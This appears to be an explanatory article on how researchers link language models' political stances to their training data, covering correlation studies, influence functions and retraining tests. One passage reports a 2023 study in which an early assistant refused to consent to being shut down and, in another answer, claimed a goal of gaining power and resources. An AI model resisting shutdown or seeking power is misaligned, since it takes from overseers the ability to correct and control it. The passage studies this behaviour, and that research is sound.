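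The models' own stances came from the European voting-advice statements described earlier, averaged within each policy. Ceron and colleagues then compared each model with its training data using the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For corpus stances *x* and model stances *y*, it is

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²)

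where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over the eight policies. Across seven pairs of model and dataset, the average was 0.88. Six of the seven were statistically significant. Pythia was the exception, with a correlation of 0.66 with the Pile.

The first version of the study also compared training stages. The OLMo 2 base model already took the same sides as the finished assistant on most policies, though less strongly. The correlation was 0.88 between the base model and the pretraining corpus, and 0.93 between the preference-trained model and the preference data. Ceron and colleagues hypothesise from this small rise that pretraining already sets the political lean, which other researchers dispute. They acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish between post-training strengthening a stance and only making the model answer more consistently.

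### How much weight the correlation can bear

Each correlation is computed from only eight pairs of numbers, so the usual 95% confidence intervals are wide. The interval around 0.88 runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and the interval around Pythia's 0.66 runs from −0.08 to 0.93. Pythia's result is therefore compatible with no relationship or with one as strong as OLMo's. Five of the seven correlations are for OLMo models, so the average covers only three model families and counts OLMo five times.

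Pythia's weaker fit probably has little to do with its corpus, because the Pile's positions on the eight policies are almost identical to RefinedWeb's. A more likely cause is that Pythia, a weak model, was guessing.

A bigger difficulty is that every column of the table is positive in the first four rows and negative in the last four, so a model can correlate highly with a corpus by matching only the signs. A hypothetical model that took the left-leaning side on all eight policies with equal force, scoring 1 in the first four rows and −1 in the rest, would have a correlation of 0.93 with OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, 0.91 with RefinedWeb and 0.90 with the Pile. These are all above the average of 0.88 for the real models, and the hypothetical model could have acquired its lean from anything, including a few thousand post-training examples.

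The correlation also depends on how researchers name the policies. If they renamed the last four so that support was always the left-leaning position, for example by changing "restrictive migration policy" to "open migration policy", the imaginary model would score 1 on everything. Its scores would not vary, so there would be no correlation to compute, even though the model and the corpus were the same. A harder test is whether models lean furthest left on the policies where their own corpora do, and the published averages do not isolate that.

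The corpora are also too similar for a match to identify the one a model trained on. Ceron and colleagues report that the pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, and that the Pile and RefinedWeb reach 0.997. Arithmetic then limits how badly a model can fit the wrong corpus. If a model has correlation *r* with one corpus, and that corpus has correlation *ρ* with a second, the model's correlation with the second must lie within

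*rρ* ± √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *ρ*²))

If a model's stances correlate with its own corpus at *r* = 0.88 and the two corpora correlate at *ρ* = 0.96, the model's correlation with the other corpus must be between 0.71 and 0.98. The model therefore fits the other corpus fairly well even if it never trained on it. For the Pile and RefinedWeb, the range narrows to 0.84–0.91.

This is partly because many pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and differ mainly in how developers filter it. Shared sources could explain why models from different companies have similar stances. They could also produce a correlation between a model's stances and the political content of any corpus, whichever documents the model learned from.

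Language models did the labelling, and they may share a slant with the models under study. If Qwen tends to read an ambiguous article about policing as critical of the police, and OLMo tends to favour the critical side, the corpus and the model will appear to agree more than they do. The comparison with human annotators limits this problem, but a comparison of 200 documents cannot rule it out.

The instructions for the left–right labels also rely on American politics. They list "death tax" and "pro-life" as right-leaning terms and define the left as Democratic or progressive, but the statements put to the models are European. This mismatch mainly affects the counts of left and right documents, because the policy labels use broader descriptions, such as border control and limits on immigration. But the policy labels still group an American column about the Mexican border with a European statement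 about asylum seekers.

### Opinions on Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) used 32 questions instead of eight policies and added a comparison with people. The questions came from a survey in which political scientists asked Americans about US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. Between 1,500 and 2,158 people answered each question. One case concerned whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The court sided with the churches, and 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed.

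They asked eight models each question 30 times, varying the wording and answer order. To measure the political lean of a corpus, they searched it for keywords associated with each case. For a case about execution methods, the keywords were "lethal injection", "capital punishment" and the names of the two parties, Baze and Rees. This gave between 57 and 2,005 documents per case from Dolma, the pretraining corpus of the first OLMo models. They skipped documents longer than about 4,000 words because the scoring model couldn't handle them.

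That model, Llama 3 70B, scored each document from 1 (strongly against the court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour) or marked it as unrelated. The corpus's position on the case was the average score, rescaled from 0 to 1. On a few dozen documents, the rank correlation between Llama's scores and a human annotator's was 0.68. The correlation between two human annotators on the first 20 was 0.76. Dropping a random fifth of the documents did not significantly change the results, but that only tests for noise. Different keywords might have found different kinds of writing, and searching for the names of the parties probably favours legal commentary over everyday argument.

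The two OLMo models, which trained on Dolma itself, had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with it. With 32 cases, a correlation of 0.63 has a confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.80, which is narrower than in the eight-policy study. At that correlation, differences between cases in the corpus account for about 40% of the variation in the model's answers. Most models showed no significant correlation with the survey respondents.

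To check that the models really fitted the corpora better than the people, Xu and colleagues used the Williams test. Comparing two correlations directly would be misleading here, because both use the same model's answers to the same questions. Let *r*₁ be the model's correlation with the first source, *r*₂ its correlation with the second, and *r*₁₂ the correlation between the two sources. In its usual form, the test computes

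*t* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) × √[(*n* − 1)(1 + *r*₁₂) / (2*K*(*n* − 1)/(*n* − 3) + ¼(*r*₁ + *r*₂)²(1 − *r*₁₂)³)]

where *n* is the number of questions and *K* = 1 − *r*₁² − *r*₂² − *r*₁₂² + 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂. A large *t* means that the gap is unlikely to be chance.

By this test, the two OLMo models and GPT-4o matched Dolma and two other web corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR, significantly better than they matched the surveyed groups. Llama 3 70B had a higher correlation with RedPajama (0.53) than with Democratic respondents (0.48), but by the same test the difference was well within chance.

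The same formula shows that the eight-policy comparison has little power to distinguish one corpus from another. Suppose a model's correlation with its own corpus is 0.88, and that corpus has a correlation of 0.96 with a second one. The model's correlation with the second corpus would have to be about 0.76 or lower for the difference to be significant.

GPT-4o's result casts doubt on the conclusion that models take their views from their own training data. OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4o trained on, yet the model's stances correlate with the political content of Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR. The same is true of Google's Gemma, whose corpus is also unknown. Six of the eight models had significant correlations with all three corpora, and the three are highly correlated with one another. The evidence suggests that these models agree with English-language web text in general more than with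 American survey respondents. Only the two OLMo models trained on exactly the corpus that Xu and colleagues examined, and their stances also correlate with corpora they did not train on.

The two exceptions were BLOOMZ and T0. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, showed no significant correlation with any of the corpora, perhaps because much of its training text was in other languages. T0 correlated most strongly with C4, the web corpus it was pretrained on, but this correlation was not significant either. Llama 3 70B also complicates the comparison because it both scored the documents and was one of the models tested.

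Xu and colleagues searched two post-training datasets for documents about the 32 cases. They found relevant documents for only 15 cases in one dataset and 10 in the other, and saw no significant correlation. With so little text on each case, they could easily have missed a real effect, especially since post-training may change how a model answers in general without mentioning any particular case.

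### Corpora that lean in different directions

These comparisons look across issues within a single corpus to test whether a model leans left where its corpus does. To separate cause from correlation, a researcher needs to compare models trained on different corpora on the same issue. If one corpus favours restricting migration, another opposes it, and each model takes the same side as its corpus, a general leftward habit cannot explain the result. The table contains no such case, because all its corpora lean the same way on each of the eight policies.

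Migration comes closest. The Pile's position is almost balanced at −0.07, and filtering out 75 of the 533 opposing documents in the sample would make it positive. OLMo 2's SFT data lean strongly against restriction, at −0.67. It would be informative if a model trained on the Pile moved sharply against restriction after that fine-tuning, although the shift could also come from the model answering more clearly. Smaller gaps in strength between corpora might help too, but the noise in scores based on eight policies would probably hide their effect on a model.

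Other corpora may differ more. *From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, a corpus used for three earlier Google models, T5, PaLM and LaMDA. Language models labelled the documents while playing a range of personas, to give several political perspectives on each topic. The study then used equivalence tests, which check whether two shares are close enough to treat as equal, and corrected for running many tests.

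They found strong progressive leanings in C4 on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but fairly balanced coverage of economic topics. This seems to conflict with the table, where documents opposing liberal economic policy outnumber supporting ones by nearly three to one in the Pile and by an even larger ratio in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. C4 may differ on economics, which would make it useful for the comparison across corpora. The personas may also have labelled economic writing differently, or the topics may not match "liberal economic policy". Someone would need to label C4 and the Pile with the same method to find out.

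*From Data to Model in Bias* also compared the corpus with models' answers and tested how fine-tuning changed those answers. Its evidence that bias can pass from web text into a model is consistent with the other two studies. Fine-tuning is closer to a causal test than correlation is, because the researchers change the data themselves. But it shows what extra training on chosen text can do to a pretrained model, and the original corpus might have affected the model differently.

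Training data is more likely to differ in political direction between languages and countries than between two English-language filters of the same web archive. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested models on 60 issues concerning the United States and China and found that their bias varied with the developer's country and the language of the question, but it did not measure the training data. Chinese and American models also differ in their post-training and in the rules their developers must follow, and Chinese-language web text contains state media, so comparing the models cannot by itself show which difference explains their bias.

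The cleanest comparison would train two models with the same architecture and training recipe on corpora that differ on a single issue. Researchers could make the second corpus by copying the first and removing most of the documents on one side of the migration debate, then retrain and test both models on the same statements. If only the answers on migration changed, the mix of documents would have caused the change, but the result would not show which documents had the most effect.

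## How influence functions estimate the effect of one document

The direct way to find the documents that matter most is to retrain the model without each document in turn. Doing this for the 365 million web passages that Chang and colleagues searched would take 365 million training runs. Influence functions estimate the result of each run from the already trained model. Statisticians devised them in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation changes an estimate, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

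### From a slope to a score

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from the effect of removing one document. The same steps work in a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, the probability that it answers "for" when asked about a certain policy. It was trained on 100 documents, 60 for the policy and 40 against.

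The derivation uses three quantities:

- The *loss* on a document is larger the worse the model predicts it. For language models, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text. Here it is −ln θ for a document in favour and −ln(1 − θ) for one against. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss, *J*(θ) = −0.6 ln θ − 0.4 ln(1 − θ), which is θ = 0.600.
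- The *gradient* is the slope of the loss as θ rises. For a document in favour it is −1/θ, or −1.667 at θ = 0.6, so the document pulls θ upward. For a document against, it is 1/(1 − θ), or 2.5, a downward pull. The 60 upward pulls and the 40 downward pulls both add up to 100, which is why θ settles at 0.6.
- The *Hessian* is the curvature of the average loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as θ moves. Here it is *J*″ = 0.6/θ² + 0.4/(1 − θ)² = 4.167. When the curvature is high, an extra pull moves the parameter only a short way before the other documents balance it.

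Now let document *d* count for slightly more or less than the others, by adding ε times its loss, *L*(*d*, θ), to the average. Ordinary training has ε = 0. Setting ε to −1/*n* removes *d* from a corpus of *n* documents, because 1/*n* is the weight it had. For any ε, training ends where the total slope is zero:

*J*′(θ) + ε*L*′(*d*, θ) = 0

If ε changes a little, θ must shift by just enough to keep the total at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

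*J*″ × dθ/dε + *L*′(*d*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −*L*′(*d*) / *J*″

Removing the document moves ε from 0 to −1/*n*, so θ changes by about *L*′(*d*) / (*nJ*″). For a document in favour, this is −1.667 / (100 × 4.167) = −0.004. The formula therefore predicts that the model would answer "for" with probability 0.596. Retraining on the other 99 documents gives 59/99, which is also 0.596.

A real model has billions of parameters, so the gradient is a list with one slope for each of them. The Hessian is a table showing how the slope for each parameter changes as each of the others moves, and dividing by the curvature becomes multiplying by the inverse of that table, H⁻¹. The researcher also chooses a quantity *f* to explain, such as the logarithm of the probability of a particular answer. The score of document *d* is then

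score(*d*) = −(1/*n*) ∇*f* · H⁻¹∇*L*(*d*)

∇ is the gradient at the trained parameters, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The score estimates *f*(*D*) − *f*(*D* without *d*). With the minus sign in front, a positive score means the document supports the answer, so removing it would lower *f*. In the example, a document in favour scores 0.004 and a document against scores −0.006.

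Papers use different sign conventions for influence scores. Koh and Liang measure how the loss changes when a document gets more weight, so a supporting document gets a negative score. Many papers also drop the factor 1/*n*. Dropping it doesn't affect the ranking, but the score then no longer measures how far the answer would move.

When *f* is the log-probability of an answer, it equals minus the loss on that answer, so the formula compares the loss gradients of the answer and the document after correcting for curvature. A document scores high if training on it would move the parameters in the same direction as training on the answer.

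The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neither is true of large language models, because developers stop training earlier and many parameter settings fit the data equally well. The loss may therefore be flat or curve downward in some directions. The usual fix replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and adds a small constant to its diagonal. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) explains that this changes what the formula estimates. It now estimates what would happen if the trained model fitted *d* slightly more closely while staying near its current parameters and predictions. Researchers have to test whether that matches the effect of retraining from scratch.

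Each score also applies to only one checkpoint. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) points out that scores from two checkpoints describe different local problems, so their sizes are not comparable. If a newspaper column scores higher in a base model than in the assistant made from it, the difference doesn't show that post-training weakened the column's influence.

### Why the scores do not add up

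The formula predicts the effect of removing a group of documents by adding up their scores. The table compares those predictions with the results of retraining the one-parameter model, first with 100 documents and then with 100,000 in the same ratio.

| Training documents | Removed | Predicted probability of "for" | Probability after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for, 40 against | 1 for | 0.596 | 59/99 = 0.596 |
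| 60 for, 40 against | 1 against | 0.606 | 60/99 = 0.606 |
| 60 for, 40 against | 30 for | 0.480 | 30/70 = 0.429 |
| 60,000 for, 40,000 against | 1 for | 0.599996 | 0.599996 |
| 60,000 for, 40,000 against | 30,000 for | 0.480 | 0.429 |

The prediction for 30 documents is wrong because the formula extrapolates linearly from the slope at all 100 documents. Each remaining document has more influence as others are removed, so the thirtieth removal lowers the probability by 0.008, twice as much as the first. Recomputing the curvature for the 70 remaining documents improves the prediction to 0.450, but a researcher would have to repeat that for every group.

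Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured this error in simple classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam and recognising handwritten digits. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups of training examples, mostly of similar examples, and retrained without each group. Each group held between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Summed influence scores ranked the groups almost correctly by effect, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of the effect.

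They also showed that neither pattern has to hold in general. The derivation requires a loss with a single lowest point, which their classifiers have and language models do not. At best, summed scores might show whether a newspaper's archive or an online forum did more to shape a model's stance on immigration, but they are a poor guide to how far the stance would move if either were removed from the training data.

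Koh and colleagues note that summed scores can also miss the effect of a cluster of similar examples. If a column appears on 100 websites, each copy gets a low score, because without it the model would still have learned from the other 99.

The rows for 100,000 documents show why a widely shared opinion has no single source. All 60,000 documents in favour have the same score, and one document changes the answer by 0.000004. Detecting that difference by sampling would take more than 100 billion answers from each of the two models. Removing 30,000 documents, however, changes the answer exactly as much as removing 30 did in the small corpus, because the model's answer depends on the ratio between the two sides.

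Real documents differ in length and wording, so an attribution method always ranks one of them first. For a common opinion, the first document may score only slightly higher than thousands of others. Checking how quickly the scores fall down the list can show this. If the hundredth document scores nearly as high as the first, presenting the first as the origin of the opinion would be misleading.

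### Choosing what to measure

Researchers can set *f* to any number that changes smoothly with the parameters. Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of the model's answer given the question, which excludes the probability of the question itself. This suits facts, because the answer contains the fact. An opinion is harder to isolate, because most of the words in an answer such as "Immigration should be lower because it puts pressure on public services" are about the topic, and documents on either side of the debate make them more likely. Ranking documents by their influence on this answer alone mixes those that taught the model about immigration with those that taught it which side to take.

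The usual solution is to take two answers that differ only in the side they favour, and subtract:

contrast(*d*) = score of *d* for the "for" answer − score of *d* for the "against" answer

Suppose the answers support and oppose restricting immigration, and consider three documents with invented scores:

| Document | Score for the "for" answer | Score for the "against" answer | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
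| Column calling for restriction | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Column calling for open borders | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Bulletin of migration statistics | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If we rank documents by their influence on the "for" answer alone, the column calling for open borders comes second, only slightly below the column it disagrees with. Contrasting the two answers cancels what they share and gives the two columns influence scores with opposite signs.

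Subtracting one answer's influence score from the other's is the same as setting *f* to the difference between their log-probabilities, because the slope of a difference is the difference of the slopes. The same holds for averages, so *f* can be the mean difference over many wordings of a question, which is much closer to a stance than any single answer. However, some documents may have taught the model to take sides instead of declining to answer. These documents make both answers more likely, so their influence on the difference is small or zero.

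How much the contrast matters depends on what the model learned. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that teach a given grammatical pattern, then traced pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. For two of four patterns, and for facts, ranking training documents by their influence on the correct sentence alone gave nearly the same result as ranking them by the contrast between the two sentences. The contrast was essential for the other two patterns, which were the choice between "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" and the use of words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. Opinions probably resemble these harder cases, since a single word can separate two opposing answers.

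### Making the formula affordable

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full Hessian would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute or store. Each document's gradient also has 8 billion entries. Researchers reduce the work by multiplying ∇*f* by H⁻¹ once per query and then comparing the result with every document's gradient. But every practical method still has to approximate the Hessian, shrink the gradients, or do both.

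Plain gradient similarity, the method that needs the least compute, leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. This is partly justified because a training step on document *d* moves the parameters slightly against the gradient of *d*, which changes the loss on the answer by an amount proportional to that dot product. One version, TracIn, adds up these products over several checkpoints, while others use only the finished model.

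Leaving out the curvature makes every score in the one-parameter example 4.167 times too large but doesn't change the ranking. In a large model it does, because parameters whose slopes are always large dominate the scores. Long documents also tend to rank high whatever their subject, since their gradients are larger. When Chang and colleagues corrected for the dominant parameters but not for document length, one extra training step on a top passage raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.04% on average. When they also scaled every gradient to the same magnitude, the average increase was 1.95%.

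Scaling can favour very short texts instead. Among the ten Wikipedia sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues ranked highest for each fact, an average of 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

The TrackStar method of Chang and colleagues adds further corrections. For each passage, it divides every entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size, which the training software already tracks. It then compresses the billions of entries to 65,536 by taking random weighted sums of them, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. Finally, it applies an approximate curvature correction and scales the result to length one. The score is the dot product of two of these compressed gradients, so it lies between −1 and 1.

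Their test questions shared templates, such as "X is located in the following country", so passages that merely imitated the template ranked high. To reduce this effect, they computed the curvature correction partly from the queries, which gives less weight to what the queries have in common. This might backfire with opinions. If every query is an answer in favour of restricting immigration, the correction might also give less weight to the opinion that the researcher wants to trace.

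Chang and colleagues ran TrackStar on a model with 8 billion parameters and all 160 billion tokens of its training text. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes, roughly a hundred times as much as the text. They only have to be computed once, and after that each new question only requires computing one gradient and searching the index. Some results were still noise. For a question about which language the word "Présent" belongs to, the third-ranked passage was a page repeating "Sorry, this entry is only available in".

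Scaling to length one also makes the score favour passages specific to the query over passages that affect the model strongly in general. A TrackStar score can therefore rank documents, but it doesn't estimate how much an answer would change if one were removed. Subtracting two TrackStar scores only approximates the contrast, because the method scales each answer's gradient separately.

Grosse and colleagues kept more of the curvature by using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer of the model separately. A layer's gradient is built from two much shorter lists, the numbers entering the layer and the slopes at its outputs. An earlier method, K-FAC, assumes that these two lists vary independently, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs two tables of a million entries each instead of one with a trillion. EK-FAC corrects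 some of the error from this assumption by adding another million numbers, which measure the actual curvature along the directions the two tables define.

These tables have to be fitted only once for each model. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that, for a small transformer with about 1.6 million parameters, fitting took 1.2 hours and scoring took 3.6 seconds. In large models, most of the computation goes into the documents' gradients. Grosse and colleagues could not store them, and recomputing them for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining the model, and would have to be repeated for every query.

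The researchers used two shortcuts to search the training text. The first used keyword matching to pick 10,000 passages per query, which is fast but misses documents that make a related point in different words. The second compressed the queries' gradients so that a single pass through the text could serve dozens of queries. This let them scan at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens, which was a fraction of the corpus. They also left the model's attention layers, which combine information from different words, out of the calculation. In the small transformer, those layers held a quarter of the parameters under study and accounted for 14.5% of the total influence.

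Newer software has made these methods much faster. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report running gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four graphics processors. But they were measuring speed, and they scored only 512 training passages in each run.

These methods mostly examine the finished model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead calculate the influence function exactly by working backward through the training run. Suppose the one-parameter model starts at θ = 0.5 and takes two training steps, first on a document in favour and then on one against. Each step moves θ by 0.05 times the slope. The first step takes θ to 0.6 and the second brings it down to 0.475. The calculation runs in reverse:

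1. *Last step.* The document against lowered θ by 0.125, so its score is −0.125.
2. *Effect on earlier changes.* A higher θ would have made the last step pull down harder. The curvature of the loss on the second document is 6.25, so that step cancels 0.05 × 6.25, or 31%, of any small change made before it.
3. *First step.* The document in favour raised θ by 0.1, and 69% of this survives, so its score is 0.069.

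Repeating the training without the first document gives θ = 0.4, a drop of 0.075, so the estimate of 0.069 is close. A document's score in MAGIC therefore depends on the training documents that came after it, as well as on how the document compares with the finished model.

Working backward requires the model's parameters at every training step, and a real run has many steps. MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which saves a few checkpoints and recomputes the other parameters when needed. The storage and the extra computation grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Ilyas and Engstrom found that each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That is practical when fine-tuning a small model but not when pretraining a large one.

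This calculation gives the researcher a score for every document at once. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that one such calculation predicts the effect of removing any group of documents. Each prediction is a sum of the scores of the documents in the group, so it gets less accurate as the group grows, as in the one-parameter example.

MAGIC also estimates something narrower than retraining can measure, because it fixes the random starting parameters and the order of the documents. It estimates how one particular model would have differed, not what new runs would produce on average. It only works if a small change in a document's weight has a small and steady effect, which is not true of many standard training recipes. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the validity of the scores depends on the recipe. One workaround is to begin the calculation after the first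 few hundred steps, but the documents from those steps then get no scores. Brazilek and colleagues studied Wikipedia edits about animal welfare, using TrackStar to measure similarity and MAGIC to measure causation.

### What Grosse and colleagues found in 2023

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, applied them to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Many of their queries were answers that an early Anthropic assistant gave in conversation.

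In one example, a user told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. It refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. In the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were about other subjects, including Anglican bishops in colonial America and an Israeli coalition government. In the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer named Hal is lonely and pleads with its crew to stay. The second was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Both passages concern the wish to stay alive, but neither shares much wording with the assistant's answer.

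The same change with model size appeared in other queries. In one, the assistant gave a plan for making paperclips as a superintelligent machine might. For the smallest model, one of the top passages was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. For the largest, almost all the top passages were articles about the dangers of powerful AI. Such articles were also the main influence on an answer in which the assistant said its goal was to gain power and resources. By this measure, articles warning about such machines made a model more likely to talk like one. Because a document can raise the probability of an answer its author would reject, this is another reason to measure a contrast.

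Influence also depended less on language in larger models. When Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown conversation into Korean and Turkish, the English passages that had influenced the original had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but considerably more in the larger ones.

Word order, however, mattered in models of every size. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* tested this with an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and training sentences that stated it in different ways. A sentence strongly influenced the answer "Zorald Pfaff" only if the name came after the description. When the name came first, deleting the description made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. The paper cautions that the formula may miss ways in which models learn such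 reversals during a full training run.

The results on concentration fit the lesson of the 100,000 documents. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Yet single passages had little effect. A score of 0.1 means that one more copy of a passage would make the whole answer about 10% more likely, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Famous quotations were the exception. For the Gettysburg Address, the top 100 passages all contained nearly identical text. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) places typical answers between splicing together a few examples and drawing evenly on millions.

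Grosse and colleagues interpret the role-playing results as support for the idea that the assistant was imitating its training text. On this view, it resisted shutdown because it had learned how characters in that text behave, not because it was planning to survive. They call the evidence against planning weak, since a learned ability to plan might draw on so many documents that none would stand out.

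The examples the researchers print are also a selection. They set aside passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because they suspected an error in the method, and the example they print for paperclips ranked fourth. Outside workers read the top passages for seven queries and judged most of them relevant, but a relevant passage is not necessarily a cause. The researchers checked their estimates against the repaired version of the question, in which the trained model shifts slightly, but they did not retrain a model without the science-fiction stories to see whether it would still object to being shut down.

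Each query was also a single answer rather than a stance measured over many wordings, and the scores came from pretrained models smaller than the one behind the assistant. The scores indicate which documents made the answer available to a base model before post-training, but not why the finished assistant gave that answer instead of another.

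## Testing influence scores against retraining

A document with a high influence score can look like the source of a model's answer without having affected it. To test whether the highest-scoring documents made a difference, researchers remove them, train a new model on the rest and measure the behaviour again. They also train a model with the same number of randomly chosen documents removed, because shrinking a corpus can change a model's answers whatever was removed.

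Suppose a model favours restricting immigration in 60 of 100 replies. If that number drops to 45 after retraining without the 10,000 top-scoring documents, but only to 59 after retraining without 10,000 random ones, the scores identified documents that influenced the model's opinion. If it drops to 59 both times, the scores failed to identify such documents, even if the top-scoring ones look relevant.

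### What retraining costs

Few researchers run this test on large models, because each comparison requires training new ones. Ettinger and colleagues' figures for Olmo 3 32B imply about 1.4 million processor-hours for one training run. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 270 models to test influence scores on grammar. The experiment took about 5,700 processor-hours, but each model had only 67 million parameters.

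Most checks are smaller still. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a common one, in which researchers continue training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. They remove the 50 to 300 highest-scoring blocks of text, retrain, and measure how much worse the model predicts 50 validation blocks. They use the same 50 blocks to compute the scores, so the test cannot show whether the scores hold for new text.

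For larger models, researchers test fewer documents. In the *dattri-LLM* experiments, Liu and colleagues checked scores for OLMo 3 7B against the effect of leaving out single training sequences, but only for 50 sequences per run. Nobody seems to have removed the top-scoring documents from a commercial-scale pretraining corpus and pretrained the model again.

### Grammar and facts with a known source

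Sindlinger and colleagues approached the problem from the other end. They removed text with a chosen property, confirmed that the model had learned the property from that text, and then checked whether influence methods could find it:

1. *Isolate.* They split the corpus into sentences that have the property and sentences that lack it.
2. *Verify.* They trained one model on everything and another on only the sentences without the property. They kept the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
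3. *Trace.* For each of those questions, they scored the training sentences and counted how many of the top ten had the property. This share is the precision.

The models used the GPT-2 architecture and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed English. Four of the properties were grammatical patterns, and the others were facts linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. To isolate a fact, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence containing both names, and sentences containing only one of them if that name was fairly rare. Their main corpus had little text on most of the facts, so they trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

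With 5.6 billion tokens, removing the grammatical sentences cut accuracy on words such as "anymore" from 86% to 54%, close to guessing. Accuracy on three of the four patterns fell to chance or below in the larger models. Facts were harder to remove. Accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model knew 261 facts that the filtered one did not, roughly two in five of the facts it had learned, so most survived the removal of the sentences that seemed to teach them.

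The table gives the precision of the best influence method for each property, using the contrast between a correct and an incorrect sentence and models trained on the most text.

| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantity words | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% | About equal |
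| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, main corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 26% | Lower |

BM25's perfect score is weak evidence that it can find causes. The two reflexive sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so subtracting one keyword score from the other leaves a search for "himself". Nearly every sentence this search returns has the property. For facts, the same subtraction leaves a search for "France", which returns any sentence that mentions the country. BM25 did much better on facts when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct answer alone.

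Even 26% is far better than chance, because a given fact appears in very few of the roughly five million scored sentences. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods, though TrackStar did slightly better on facts. Plain gradient similarity was always the weakest.

For grammar, most of the sentences that lacked the property were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences that K-FAC found in Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some had the right relation but the wrong subject, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany when the question was about France.

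Either the method is picking out the wrong sentences, or the model partly learned its facts from single names. Sindlinger and colleagues find the second explanation reasonable up to a point, since sentences with one name are far more common and a model can do well by learning which answers are likely in general. Their retraining cannot show which explanation is right, because they removed the sentences that had the property rather than those that scored highest. They also trained each model from a single random start and drew their top ten from a sample of the corpus.

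### Removing the sentences that score highest

Dai and colleagues tested influence scores by retraining, though for grammar rather than opinions. They trained five models, identical except for their random starting parameters, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and scored every sentence for its influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they ranked the sentences that did not contain it, then retrained without the 60,000 highest-scoring ones, about 2.5% of the corpus.

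In all 15 patterns and all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy on test sentences not used in the scoring. Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most words with the test sentences lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary does not explain the result.

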